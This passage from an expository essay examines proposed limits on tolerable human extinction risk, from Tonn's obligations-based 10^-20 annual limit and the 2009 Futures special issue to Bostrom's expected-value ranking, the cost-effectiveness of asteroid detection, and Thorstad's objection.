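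*Unfinished Business* contrasts this view with one on which extinction is bad because of the welfare that humanity could otherwise have achieved over its lifetime. Someone who holds the welfare view has to consider how many people would live and how well, while someone who holds the unfinished business view has to consider what humanity still has to do, how long it will take, and how large a chance of failure people should accept.

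If the work takes *T* years and people accept a probability *f* that extinction interrupts it, the annual risk must be at most about *f* divided by *T*. This reconstruction gives the following limits:

| Time needed to finish | Annual limit if a 1% chance of failure is acceptable | Chance of failure at an annual risk of 10^-20 |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand years | 10^-5 | 10^-17 |
| A million years | 10^-8 | 10^-14 |
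| A billion years | 10^-11 | 10^-11 |

Even for a project lasting a billion years, accepting a 1% chance of failure gives an annual limit a billion times looser than Tonn's 10^-20. Reaching 10^-20 would require a total chance of failure no higher than one in a hundred billion. People do not normally demand such certainty, even from projects they care about greatly. A defender of Tonn's limit could reply that this project is unlike any other, particularly if it includes the rescue of all Earth-life that Tonn described in 2002. But that reply depends on how much would be lost, and estimating the loss requires the kind of total that the idea of unfinished business seemed to avoid.

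The answer also depends on whether the work ever ends. If it consists of particular discoveries and reforms, the obligation weakens as people complete them, and finishing sooner can be safer than proceeding cautiously. A society that needs 100,000 years to finish, at an annual extinction risk of 10^-8, has a 10^-3 chance of failing. One that finishes in 1,000 years, at an annual risk of 10^-7, has a 10^-4 chance. An annual limit of 5 × 10^-8 would permit the slower society and rule out the faster one, even though the faster one is more likely to succeed. For a task of this kind, a limit on cumulative risk makes more sense than an annual one.

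No constant annual risk above zero would be low enough to keep life going indefinitely. The risk would have to keep falling, so the limit cannot be a single fixed number.

### Maintaining options

The third obligation is to leave later people able to choose their own future, rather than choosing it for them, because the living do not know what those people will want. Tonn and Tonn later described this as allowing future generations to explore "their own paths through time and space".

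Extinction permanently removes every option. If a generation is cautious, its successors can still choose to take more risk, but they may never exist to make that choice if it is reckless. This argument does not assume that the future will be happy or productive. Someone who doubts that human life will go well can still accept it, because later generations would be in a better position to judge.

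The obligation is hard to turn into a number because options have no natural unit. One could divide the risk that people accept of losing a single option, such as the use of a particular mineral, by the number of options that extinction would destroy, but the result would depend on how one counted them. Settling other planets could count as one option or as one per planet, and each further subdivision would lower the limit.

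Counting generations is less arbitrary. If a generation lasts a century, a billion years contains ten million generations. If people alive today would accept an annual risk of one in a million of depriving a single generation of all its choices, the limit for extinction, which would deprive ten million generations of theirs, is ten million times lower, or 10^-13 a year. To reach 10^-20 this way, they would have to either lower the accepted risk for each generation by another factor of ten million or count individual people again, which repeats the calculation under fairness.

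This obligation applies more clearly than Tonn's other two to outcomes short of extinction, such as a permanent tyranny or the exhaustion of an irreplaceable resource.

The measures needed to meet a limit on extinction risk might close some options for later generations. Suppose the only way to keep the annual risk below 10^-20 were to ban a whole field of research forever and enforce the ban by watching every laboratory. Later generations would be safer, but they would lose the freedom to pursue that research and perhaps to end the surveillance. A limit on extinction risk does not help a person who values both survival and choice decide how much of one to give up for the other.

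### How far the limits move when the assumptions change

The limit based on future lives is the expected loss of life that people will tolerate, divided by the number of lives at stake. A thousandfold change in either number therefore changes the limit by a factor of a thousand.

| Assumptions in the reconstruction | Annual limit |
|---|---|
| 10^17 future lives; expected loss of 10^-3 lives a year | 10^-20 |
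| A thousand times fewer lives | 10^-17 |
| A thousand times more lives | 10^-23 |
| A tolerated loss a thousand times greater | 10^-17 |
| A thousand times fewer lives and a thousand times greater loss | 10^-14 |
| A thousand times more lives and a thousand times smaller loss | 10^-26 |

The number of future lives depends on population, lifespan and how long humanity lasts. Estimates of population and lifespan might be wrong by a factor of ten or so if people remain on Earth, but estimates of how long humanity lasts could be wrong by a factor of a million. Counting only the people who would live during the next thousand years reduces the number of lives from 10^17 to 10^11 and loosens the limit to 10^-14. If Tonn's thousand-year planning horizon had also determined whose lives he counted, a limit of 10^-20 would imply that he tolerated an expected loss of only one life in a billion years.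 He seems more likely to have set his limit using a much longer future or a different kind of calculation.

There is no similarly obvious way to choose the tolerated loss. Kent took his from British radiation policy, where a public body had set the figures and could explain them. The reconstruction gets its loss of 10^-3 lives a year only by working backwards from Tonn's result. Someone who thinks tolerating a loss of one life a year is already very cautious, given how many lives ordinary policies put at risk, would reach a limit of 10^-17.

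Every figure in the table is far stricter than the limits regulators use. The loosest, 10^-14, is a hundred million times lower than one in a million. No assessor could demonstrate that a risk is as low as even 10^-14, so an error of a few orders of magnitude would make little practical difference. The choice of formula can matter much more. Giving each later person the same protection as a person today leads to a limit of 10^-6, and requiring a 99% chance of finishing a thousand-year project leads to 10^-5. Both limits are in the range regulators already work with, and both are defensible readings of the obligations Tonn named. They differ from 10^-20 mainly because of a moral judgement about whether the loss grows with the number of people who would never live.

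The limit also depends on whether one allows, as Kent did, for other dangers that could cut the future short. With his example of a constant annual extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 from other causes, the limit reconstructed from future lives loosens from 10^-20 to 10^-15. Someone who reasons from obligations has grounds to reject this adjustment, because it would let a generation that had neglected many dangers add new ones more freely than a careful generation could, and neglecting one duty does not normally excuse a person from another.

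### Whether the three limits support one another

Three separate arguments that lead to similar numbers can be good evidence that the numbers are sound, but much weaker evidence if the arguments share their main assumptions.

The three obligations differ in content, and each can fail while the others hold. A humanity that had completed its great projects would have no unfinished business, but would still owe its descendants fair treatment and a range of choices. People living under a permanent tyranny would have few options, even if every generation bore the same small risk of extinction. A society might share its risks fairly and keep its options open without accomplishing much.

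The three limits are less independent than the obligations behind them. In the reconstructions, all the limits that take account of the future become stricter in proportion to the length of time considered. If a billion years is a thousand times too long, each of these limits is a thousand times too strict, and their agreement would not reveal the mistake. They also depend on a chosen level of tolerable loss, and similarly cautious choices would produce similarly strict limits. Unless Tonn took his inputs from separate sources, finding all three limits at or below 10^-20 adds little to the case for any one of them.

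The moral arguments are somewhat more independent of each other. Fairness and maintaining options are both owed to later people, so someone who denies that merely possible people have claims on the living can reject both. That objection may not apply to unfinished business, which can rest on the importance of projects that people have already begun. But unfinished business alone supports a limit near 10^-20 only if one demands near-certainty that those projects will be finished.

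### Later versions of the obligations

Tonn later changed the list of obligations and, in an article in the *Journal of Cosmology*, extended the framework from human deaths and human extinction to the mass extinction of other species. He again obtained strict standards. He argued that humanity met those for human extinction and the extinction of all life "by chance, not by design", and was nowhere near meeting the others.

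Five years later, Tonn and Stiefel used three perspectives called fairness, maintain options and no regrets. "No regrets" may be a new name for unfinished business, since leaving important work undone is an obvious cause for regret, but the idea itself could also have changed.

Tonn and Stiefel connected these perspectives with six levels of action. At Level I society does nothing, and at Level VI it moves to an extreme war footing, with whole economies organised around reducing the risk of extinction. They expressed the risk as a lower and an upper probability, a range that analysts can use when the evidence does not justify a single figure. If the range runs from zero to 1%, the true risk might be within a limit of 10^-20 or far above it. In such a case, a graded set of responses can work better than a rule that only permits or forbids.

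The list of obligations had grown by 2021, when Tonn's *Anticipation, Sustainability, Futures and Human Extinction* devoted one chapter to "Twelve Perpetual Obligations" and another to institutions that could anticipate threats over very long periods. A longer list makes it harder to attach a number to each obligation and makes conflicts between them more likely.

### A restatement for physicians

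In 2025 Bruce and Christopher Tonn presented the obligations to doctors in the American Medical Association's journal of ethics. They treat the duty to future generations as the counterpart of a physician's duty to do no harm. They write that, besides preventing extinction, the living should leave sustainable societies and systems of production, protect the essential nature of being human, and maintain options for later generations. They cite the 2021 book for this list and give no numerical limit on the risk of extinction.

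Tonn and Tonn's main concern is motivation. People find it hard to imagine more than a few years ahead, become anxious when asked to think about death, and worry about having to give up income for strangers in an unimaginable future. Tonn and Tonn suggest that medicine can make the subject more concrete, because doctors protect life "one patient at a time". The concessions patients make to stay healthy as they age could similarly help people understand the sacrifices the living may have to make as humanity ages.

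They also recommend speaking of children, grandchildren and later descendants instead of future generations in the abstract. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who in their account argued that a just society must concern itself with at least the next two generations. An appeal to grandchildren may well persuade more people than an appeal to the next billion years, but it cannot support the 2009 limit of 10^-20 a year. Two generations of ten billion people each are 2 × 10^10 lives, so tolerating the same expected loss of 10^-3 lives a year would give an annual limit of 5 × 10^-14, which is several million times higher.

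The medical comparison has a similar limitation. A doctor who cares for one patient at a time does not give that patient better care because many others are waiting. Medical ethics of this kind supports protecting each life, which is close to the simplest version of fairness. It does not directly support adding up lives across generations, the step that made the extinction limits so strict.

Tonn and Tonn suggest that medical schools could consider covering extinction in their ethics courses, and that futurists could learn from how doctors help people face death. They also suggest that physicians might discuss the interests of descendants with patients at suitable moments, but admit that putting this into practice needs much more thought.

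Tonn and Tonn give falling fertility as their example of a shared problem. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. They give rates of 1.4 for Japan and 1.1 for South Korea, and an estimate of 2.2 for the world in 2024. They warn that humanity would eventually die out if the world rate fell below 2.1 and never recovered.

The condition that fertility never recovers is demanding. If every country had South Korea's rate, each generation would be a little over half the size of the one before, and a population of eight billion would fall to zero in about 35 generations. At thirty years per generation, this would take roughly a thousand years, during which people could change their minds many times. Groups that favoured larger families would also make up a growing share of the population if their children kept the preference.

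Such a slow decline would be hard to judge by an annual limit. For most of the thousand years, the chance of the last person dying within the next year would be close to zero, so the annual risk could stay below 10^-20 while eventual extinction became steadily more likely. A limit on cumulative risk over a thousand years, the horizon Tonn had suggested in 2009, would make the danger apparent much earlier.

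Two of the obligations also conflict over fertility. Tonn and Tonn propose that doctors tell patients who want children about the doctors' commitment to them and their descendants, which leaves other people free to have none. If births stayed too low because people in every generation freely preferred small families, preventing extinction would require persuading or pressing some of them to have more children, even though the living are also obliged to let later generations find their own paths.

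## The 2009 special issue and attempts to measure the risk

A limit on extinction risk is useful only if someone can estimate the actual risk and compare the two. Tonn published his limit on the risk the living may tolerate in the seventh issue of *Futures* for 2009, separately from the special issue on human extinction that he and Donald MacGregor edited as the tenth. The special issue covered how extinction could come about and whether people expect it. Judging by the abstracts, none of its articles derives a tolerable probability.

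### How humanity might die out

In *Are we doomed?*, their introduction to the issue, Tonn and MacGregor (2009) thought that killing the last of humanity would be difficult, but that several hazards might combine in unlikely ways to do it. Goux-Baudiment (2009), in *Tomorrow will die*, thought that almost no single event could end the species unless the planet suddenly burst. People live on every continent and in almost every climate, so even a disaster that killed nearly everyone would probably leave survivors somewhere. Several contributors therefore wrote scenarios in which one disaster follows another. In futures studies, a scenario is an account of how a future might come about, and its writer need not think that future likely.

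Tonn and MacGregor (2009), in *A Singular Chain of Events*, built their scenario from three blocks of events. In the first, disasters severely reduce the human population within a few years. In the second, civilisation regresses, the survivors lose their technology and the population falls further. In the third, global environmental events strike people who no longer have the means to cope. The scenario ends with the last human dying of asphyxiation by the year 3000.

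The order of the blocks matters because an environmental change that an industrial society could survive might kill a few scattered communities that lack machines, food stores or medicine. An assessor who considers each hazard separately, and assumes each time that it strikes a healthy civilisation, will underestimate the danger of several in succession. Tonn and Tonn still cited the scenario in 2025 to make the point that lesser risks can compound when one follows another.

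The scenario has no probability attached, but a simple example shows how it bears on Tonn's limit. Suppose the first block has a 1 in 100 chance of happening within a thousand years and a 1 in 100 chance of leading to the second, which in turn has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to the fatal third. The whole chain then has a probability of one in a million over the thousand years, or about 10^-9 a year. Tonn's limit of 10^-20, read as an annual figure, allows only 10^-17 over the same period. Most people would call this story far-fetched, but it is a hundred billion times as probable as the limit allows. To meet the limit, each of the three steps would need a probability of about 1 in 500,000.

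Carpenter and Bishop's *A review of previous mass extinctions and historic catastrophic events* (2009) examined the possible causes of prehistoric mass extinctions, along with later catastrophes and recent losses of species, to understand how events would have to interact to end humanity. Comparison with earlier species is imperfect because humans can protect themselves by storing food for years and building shelters, but can also endanger themselves with nuclear weapons.

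Carpenter and Bishop used this history in their scenario *The seventh mass extinction* (2009), which runs from 2010 to about 2080. Global warming first brings famine, flooding and wars over resources. Terrorism then increases under a new world order, and someone releases a series of deadly genetically engineered organisms. Finally, an object from space hits the Earth, causing earthquakes, tsunamis, more famine and eventually an ice age.

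The impact is by far the easiest of these events to assign a frequency. Kent used an estimate that an asteroid ten kilometres across strikes about once in 100 million years, which makes the chance of a strike during the scenario's seventy years about 7 × 10^-7. Smaller objects strike more often, and one might kill the rest of a population already reduced by famine and disease. Nobody has comparable records for a terrorist release of engineered organisms, and the chance that all these events happen within one lifetime depends on how likely such a release is.

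In *Human extinction scenario frameworks*, Lopes and colleagues (2009) offered what the issue's introduction presented as the first framework for writing such scenarios. They justified writing scenarios as a way to learn how to change before a catastrophe strikes. This is a good reason to write them even when their probabilities are unknown. For example, a reader can learn from *A singular chain of events* that survivors would need to preserve technical knowledge, whether the chance of the first block is 1% or one in a million.

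Scenarios are much less useful for working out whether a risk exceeds a limit. Each describes one route to extinction, while the total risk includes every route, most of which nobody has written down. Detail can also mislead, because adding an event to a story often makes it more convincing but can never make it more probable. Goux-Baudiment seems to have recognised that a coherent story is not a forecast. She wrote that moving her timeline by some fifty years would not affect its coherence, and she left readers to judge whether the events were about to happen.

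### The hazards covered, and the absence of AI

Nuclear war and climate change were prominent in the issue. In *World on fire*, Morgan (2009) called them the two "fires" of industrial civilisation. The first was the tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, with automated systems ready to launch them on warning of an attack. The second was runaway warming, which was slower. He also discussed the obstacles that kept governments from taking even the first steps against either.

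In *Risks and threats to civilization, humankind, and the earth*, Coates (2009) thought that events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 had drawn attention away from geophysical and astronomical dangers. He proposed a scale of devastation based on the number of deaths, a timeframe from the present to the end of the Earth, and a set of questions for policymakers. The scale measures an event's severity, not its likelihood. It also barely distinguishes an event that kills 99% of people from one that kills everyone, a difference that matters greatly to anyone who counts future lives.

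In *Demographic collapse*, Bainbridge (2009) considered low birth rates as a hazard that could threaten human survival without any disaster. Births in modern societies had fallen below the level needed to balance low death rates, where demographers had expected them to settle. Birth rates in every European Union country were too low to sustain the population indefinitely, and Bainbridge thought a shared global culcould spread the pattern everywhere. He treated the United States as a notable exception, though births there have since fallen too. He found both the moderate and the radical remedies unsatisfactory and suggested that the species might survive only by evolving into something no longer human.

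His suggestion means that an assessor would have to define extinction before estimating its risk. If people gradually became a different species and left thriving descendants, a biologist might record the extinction of *Homo sapiens* even though nobody had died early. Whether this would breach a limit on extinction risk depends on whether the limit is meant to protect a species, the people who would have lived, or the continuation of a civilisation.

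The issue also included literary history. *A literary human extinction scenario* (Tonn and Tonn, 2009), co-written by Jenna Tonn, summarised Mary Shelley's 1826 novel *The Last Man* and compared it with modern futures studies.

The abstracts of these articles do not include AI among the hazards, although the articles may mention it in passing. Its absence may have given people concerned with AI less reason to read the issue. AI is absent from Goux-Baudiment's scenario because she allowed herself no new element and no radical break, nothing "that would be unknown today, at least in theory". This rule keeps a scenario realistic but tends to exclude hazards from technologies that do not exist yet. Even in 2025, Tonn and Tonn did not include AI in their examples of existential risks, which were nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and biological terrorism.

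### What people believed about extinction

*Beliefs about Human Extinction* (Tonn, 2009) instead reports a web survey of the public about the future. Of almost 600 respondents, 45% believed that humans would become extinct. Many of them thought it could happen within 500 to 1,000 years, while others put it 5,000 or more years away.

Tonn then used logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic is associated with the odds of a yes-or-no answer when the others stay the same. Respondents who identified as secular were more likely to expect extinction than those who identified as Protestant. Older respondents were also more likely to expect it, as were those who believed that humans have little control over their future and those who thought about the future more often and found it easier to imagine.

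The last two associations affect how reliable the 45% is. If Tonn had surveyed a random sample of the population, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. But people who choose to complete a web survey about the future probably think about the future more than most. Since such people are also more likely to expect extinction, the survey may well have overstated how common the belief was. The associations also do not show what causes the belief. Feeling powerless might lead people to expect extinction, or expecting extinction might make them feel powerless.

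A bigger difficulty is that the question gave no time frame, so a respondent who said yes could have thought the risk was very small over the next few centuries. The 45% is a share of respondents and can't be read as the probability of extinction.

*Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five later survey studies, with 2,147 participants in the United States and China, that asked for the probability of extinction within a fixed period. The median American estimate for this century was 5%, and participants thought that preventing extinction deserved far more of society's resources. If the annual risk were constant, 5% a century would be equivalent to about 5 × 10^-4 a year, or 40% over a thousand years.

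A government can use these surveys to learn whether the public would support action against extinction. They are poor evidence of the risk itself, because most respondents have no way to tell an annual risk of one in a thousand from one in a billion.

### Seven ways to estimate the probability

Tonn next worked with Dorian Stiefel on better estimates. In *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, Tonn and Stiefel (2013) noted that researchers and commissions had called the risk of extinction high, but that none had based their estimates on a rigorous method suited to the task. They compared seven methods, outlined below. The first four were traditional and the other three innovative.

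| Method | What the assessors do |
|---|---|
| Simple elicitation | Ask experts directly for a probability |
| Whole-evidence Bayesian | Start with an initial probability and revise it in light of all the evidence together |
| Evidential reasoning with imprecise probabilities | Weigh the evidence and give a range where it does not support a single figure |
| Bayesian networks | Divide extinction into linked events and estimate each one given the events that lead to it |
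| Influence modelling based on environmental scans | Gather signs of change in society and nature, then model how they affect one another |
| Simple elicitation with scenarios as anchors | Give experts extinction scenarios as reference points before asking for a probability |
| Possible-worlds modelling | Use a computer to generate very many futures and count those in which humanity dies out |

Tonn and Stiefel judged the methods on nine criteria. Some were practical, such as how much work a method requires and how easily a layperson can follow it. Others covered its standing with academics and policymakers and the transparency of its inputs and results. They also considered whether it could represent the extinction event itself and use scientific estimates for contributing events, such as the frequency of asteroid impacts. The last criterion was accuracy in other contexts, because assessors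 can test a method only against events that have occurred.

No method is likely to do well on every criterion. Asking experts for a number takes little work and is easy to explain, but it may conceal how they reached their answers. A Bayesian network shows the reasoning. For the three-block scenario, the assessor would estimate the chance of the first block, then the chance of the second given the first, and so on, so critics could dispute one step at a time. But the errors multiply along with the probabilities. If each of the three estimates could be ten times too high or too low, the final figure could be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction.

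Using scenarios as anchors makes the special issue's stories part of the measurement. A scenario can remind experts of interactions they would otherwise overlook, such as a mild environmental change striking a population that has lost its technology. A vivid story can also raise their estimates, and assessors would struggle to tell how much of the increase reflected better understanding. A partial check would be to give different groups different scenarios and compare their answers.

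Possible-worlds modelling comes closest to producing a frequency that an assessor could compare with a limit, but the comparison isn't feasible for a limit as strict as Tonn's. A modeller would have to generate about 10^17 thousand-year futures to expect even one extinction at a probability of 10^-17, which would take over 3,000 years at a million futures a second. Even then, the chance of a serious mistake in the model would be far greater than 10^-17.

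Tonn and Stiefel recommended combining the methods. This makes an estimate less dependent on the faults of any one method, but it requires a rule for reconciling results that disagree. Suppose one method gives a probability of 10^-3 over a thousand years and another gives 10^-9. The ordinary average is 5 × 10^-4, while the geometric average, which is halfway between the two in orders of magnitude, is 10^-6. Both averages are far above 10^-17, so the estimated risk exceeds Tonn's limit either way, but the choice of average changes the estimate by a factor of 500.

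A later review, *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards*, also found no single best method. Its criteria included whether researchers with limited resources could use a method, which matters in a small field. The review endorsed most of Tonn and Stiefel's recommendations but described their evaluation as made from an ideal perspective. It concentrated on methods people had actually used to make claims about existential hazards.

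### From uncertain estimates to action

In their 2014 paper, Tonn and Stiefel asked what society should do with estimates this uncertain. They described the risk over a thousand years with lower and upper probabilities, the smallest and largest figures consistent with the evidence. If these are 0.1% and 20% for extinction, they are 80% and 99.9% for survival.

An assessor needs a lower probability above the limit to show that a risk exceeds it, and an upper probability at or below the limit to show that the risk is acceptable. With a limit of 10^-17 over a thousand years, it is fairly easy to show that the risk is too high, because one well-understood hazard with a small chance of killing everyone is enough. Showing that the risk is acceptable is practically impossible, because the assessor would have to rule out every hazard, including those nobody has thought of.

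Tonn and Stiefel assessed their six levels of action against different lower and upper probabilities of extinction and their three perspectives on future generations. The gap between the two probabilities can matter as much as their size. If they are 10% and 20%, the danger is clear and drastic measures may be justified. If they are one in a million and 20%, an extreme war footing, the highest of the six levels, could be necessary or an enormous waste, and research to narrow the range may be the better first step.

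The timing of the risk also matters. A 5% chance of extinction calls for a quick response if it is concentrated in the next fifty years, but leaves centuries to prepare if it is concentrated in the last fifty years of the millennium. The most drastic level is difficult to sustain. Countries have kept their economies on a war footing for several years, but none has sustained this over centuries, and trying to do so could create new dangers.

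Baum and Tonn (2015) edited another special issue of *Futures*, *Confronting future catastrophic threats to humanity*. They named the 2009 issue as a predecessor and aimed to give people more practical guidance on confronting such threats.

### Whether humanity met Tonn's standard

Tonn's view of the actual risk is hard to establish because two of his statements appear to conflict. In 2009, he argued in the *Journal of Cosmology* that humanity met its ethical standard for human extinction, though "by chance, not by design", which implies that the risk was acceptable. Five years later, he and Stiefel wrote that many people agree the risk is "high and intolerable".

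One possible explanation is that the second statement describes other people's opinion. Tonn and Stiefel wrote in 2013 that claims of a high risk lacked a rigorous method, and in 2014 they asked what society should do if an estimate exceeds the acceptable threshold. Neither passage commits Tonn to a high estimate. But he seems to have had some sympathy with the claim that the risk is high. In 2025, Tonn and Tonn wrote that futurists and many others believe the risk is substantial, and that the unintended consequences of progress have arguably increased it.

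The first statement is harder to explain if the standard was 10^-20 a year. At the frequency Kent used for ten-kilometre asteroids, these impacts alone would exceed that limit unless each had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone. Kent put that chance at between 10% and 100%, and even someone who thinks humanity is extremely resilient could hardly justify one in a trillion. Either the *Journal of Cosmology* paper used a looser standard for human extinction, or Tonn did not mean that anyone had compared an estimate with a limit.

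The second possibility has some support in the same paper. Tonn wrote that much work remained to build the "technology" for estimating the probabilities of massive losses of human life and of species extinctions over a thousand years, so he can hardly have measured the risk and found it low enough. He also counted only two standards as met, those for human extinction and the extinction of all life, the two outcomes that have never happened. Other species are dying out, and people do die early from environmental hazards. He may have meant that humanity had survived so far through luck.

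Survival is weak evidence that a risk meets a standard this strict. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years. At a constant annual extinction risk of 1 in 100,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about 5%, so survival is evidence against a natural risk much higher than that. It cannot distinguish a risk of one in a million from one of 10^-20, since humanity would probably have survived either way. It is also very weak evidence about dangers as recent as nuclear weapons.

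Tonn could also have changed his mind between 2009 and 2014, but the later abstracts describe no change. On any of these readings, "by chance" means that nobody had deliberately kept the risk within the standard, so a new hazard could have pushed the risk above it without anyone finding out.

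## The Oxford case for ranking risks by expected value

People who rank risks by expected value estimate how much each action would lower the probability of catastrophe, how much is at stake and what the action would cost, then choose the one that does the most good for the money. They do not need to know whether humanity meets a limit such as Tonn's. Nick Bostrom developed this position at Oxford in three papers published between 2002 and 2013.

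### A rule about outcomes

In 2002, Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. He added that even a chance of about 1% would deserve very serious attention because so much was at stake. His argument therefore did not depend on the risk exceeding any particular level. He wrote that using force against a country that developed a dangerous form of nanotechnology without adequate controls should reduce the threat to "an acceptable level" and go no further than necessary, but he gave no number for that level.

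In the same paper, Bostrom introduced a rule of thumb he named maxipok, which he repeated in 2013. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. A future in which many people stay poor for centuries is OK as long as humanity keeps its long-term potential. Bostrom called maxipok "a kind of satisficing rule", since every outcome above this minimum counts as good enough. But the rule sets no acceptable level of risk, so a government that followed it strictly and had already cut the risk from 10% to 1% would still cut it to 0.9% if it could.

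Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Bostrom pointed out that people can never rule out extinction, because a change in the state of empty space that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago could reach the Earth at any moment. Extinction is therefore the worst case for every action, so under maximin people should choose whichever action would be best if the end were near. Bostrom joked that this meant everyone should start partying. Maxipok avoids this result because it takes into account how likely the outcomes are.

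### What extinction would cost

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how much humanity could gain by settling other star systems. He took the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies with about 10^13 stars, and supposed that ten billion people could live around each star. That makes 10^23 people at a time, so more than 10^13 potential lives are lost for every second that settlement is delayed.

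Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, although these numbers seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay in settling them would lose only a small part of the total value, while extinction would lose all of it. If a settled supercluster could support people for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of its value, as much as a rise of one percentage point in the risk of never settling it. Bostrom therefore judged that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

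This result depends on counting people who may never exist. Bostrom also considered a utilitarian who cares mainly about people who are alive now or will come to exist. For this utilitarian, if people alive today have no real chance of benefiting from space settlement, sudden extinction would mainly cut about forty years from each of six billion lives. Bostrom compared this loss to the toll of poverty and disease, and thought that reducing existential risk would then be very important but would not outweigh everything else.

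In 2013, Bostrom showed that the argument does not need space settlement. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, it will hold 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, saves 10^8 lives in expectation. The same reduction saves 60 if only the deaths of six billion living people are counted.

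Kent had used a similar total to lower the limit on acceptable risk, but Bostrom multiplied his total by a change in probability to calculate the value of that change.

Bostrom's most ambitious estimate was 10^52 lives, for minds running on computers throughout the reachable universe. He wrote that even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being correct, reducing the risk by 10^-20 would be worth 10^20 lives. His inputs give 10^30 lives, so he understated the value by a factor of ten billion. A reduction of 10^-20 equals the entire risk that Tonn would tolerate.

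The calculation assumes that most lives are worth living, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it is lived or whether the person already exists. It also treats a small chance of saving many people as equal in value to saving the expected number for certain. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* accordingly describes the 2003 argument as one for "risk-neutral totalist utilitarians".

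Bostrom thought that non-utilitarians also had reason to care about existential risk. He quoted the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw humanity's future as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty, and he suggested that the living may have a duty to pass on what they inherited. He also argued that people remain uncertain about what is valuable, so they should keep humanity's options open until they understand it better. These reasons resemble Tonn's obligations concerning unfinished business and future choices. They support reducing existential risk but do not show that a 10^-8 reduction is worth a hundred million lives. Bostrom accepted that moral theories could differ substantially in how much priority they give to reducing existential risk.

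### What asteroid defence costs per life

Pricing a reduction in risk requires an estimate of what a given sum can achieve. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Jason Matheny (2007) made such an estimate for asteroid defense. He was at Johns Hopkins University, not Oxford, but he applied similar reasoning. A year later he wrote an article on extinction risk with Anders Sandberg and Milan Ćirković, which Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute lists on its website.

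Matheny considered a plan to detect all near-Earth asteroids over the next century and deflect any that threatened to hit. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, whose advisory board he sat on, he found that it would cost about $2.50 per year of life saved. A $20 billion programme would achieve this if it halved a one-in-a-million chance of extinction for a population of ten billion with 1.6 million years ahead of it. It would then save an expected eight billion years of life. If the population had only a thousand years ahead of it, the cost would be $4,000 per year of life.

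Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, updated Matheny's work at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, concentrating on detection programmes that governments had already funded. He used these inputs:

| Input | Newberry's estimate |
|---|---|
| Cost of the programmes | $600 million |
| Chance of an impact by an object at least 10 km across, per century | 1 in 1.5 million |
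| Chance that such an impact would cause extinction | 1% |
| Chance that advance warning would avert the damage | 5% |
| Future lives if humanity stays on Earth | 10^14 |

Multiplying the number of future lives by the three probabilities gives about 33,000 expected lives saved, or $18,000 per life. The 5% is a placeholder, and Newberry said his draft was likely to contain errors.

Newberry estimated that the most effective traditional charities save a life for about $3,500. If humanity stays on Earth and there are 10^14 future lives, detecting asteroids would cost about five times as much per life saved. With Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives, the cost would fall to $180 per life. If humanity spreads through the Solar System, Newberry estimated that each dollar spent on detection would save around 500 million lives. Whether asteroid detection saves more lives per dollar than ordinary charity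 thus depends mainly on the assumed number of future lives, which is much harder to estimate than the frequency of impacts.

### Why the ranking needs no tolerable level

Bostrom calculates the value of reducing a risk by multiplying the size of the reduction by what is at stake. Cutting a risk from 2% to 1% saves as many expected lives as cutting it from 10% to 9%. However low the risk gets, reducing it further is still valuable, but it may become too expensive. People should then move their money to whatever would do more good, and move it back if someone finds a cheaper way to reduce the first risk.

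Newberry estimated that the chance of a catastrophic impact over the next century was about 1 in 120,000 for asteroids that earlier searches might have missed, and roughly the same for comets. Comets would probably cost much more to find, because they spend most of their time far from the Sun, where astronomers can hardly see them. A regulator applying a single limit would treat the two risks alike because they are about the same size, but someone ranking them by expected value would look for the asteroids first.

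Bostrom cared about ranking risks because people willing to help strangers have limited time and money, and he feared they would spend them on projects that felt good but achieved little. He also argued that saving a billion lives would almost certainly do more good or harm through its effect on existential risk than through the lives saved. If so, even projects with no apparent connection to extinction should be judged by how they affect it.

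This approach can also use very uncertain estimates. Suppose an analysis puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The possibility of a mistake alone adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate. Bostrom argued that when the calculated probability is very small, most of the risk may come from such errors. A person ranking risks can act on the higher estimate, perhaps by paying for a second analysis, without proving that the risk is below any limit. But the benefits are uncertain too, because nobody can easily show that a research grant or a treaty cut the risk of extinction by 10^-8, or even that it did not increase it.

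### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad, then also at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, accepted for the sake of argument the use of expected value and the value of future lives. In *High risk, low reward*, he argued that believing in a high risk of extinction generally weakens the case for reducing that risk.

He began with a simple model from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in which each century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 - *r*)^*i*, so the expected value of the future is *v*(1 - *r*) + *v*(1 - *r*)^2 + ..., which equals *v*(1 - *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries of human life, while at 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand.

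Suppose that people reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks unchanged. Their chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it secures the value of this century and the expected value of those that follow, which together equal *v*/*r*. The benefit is therefore *f* × *r* × *v*/*r*, or *f* × *v*, which doesn't depend on the level of risk. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and eliminating it would be worth only one century.

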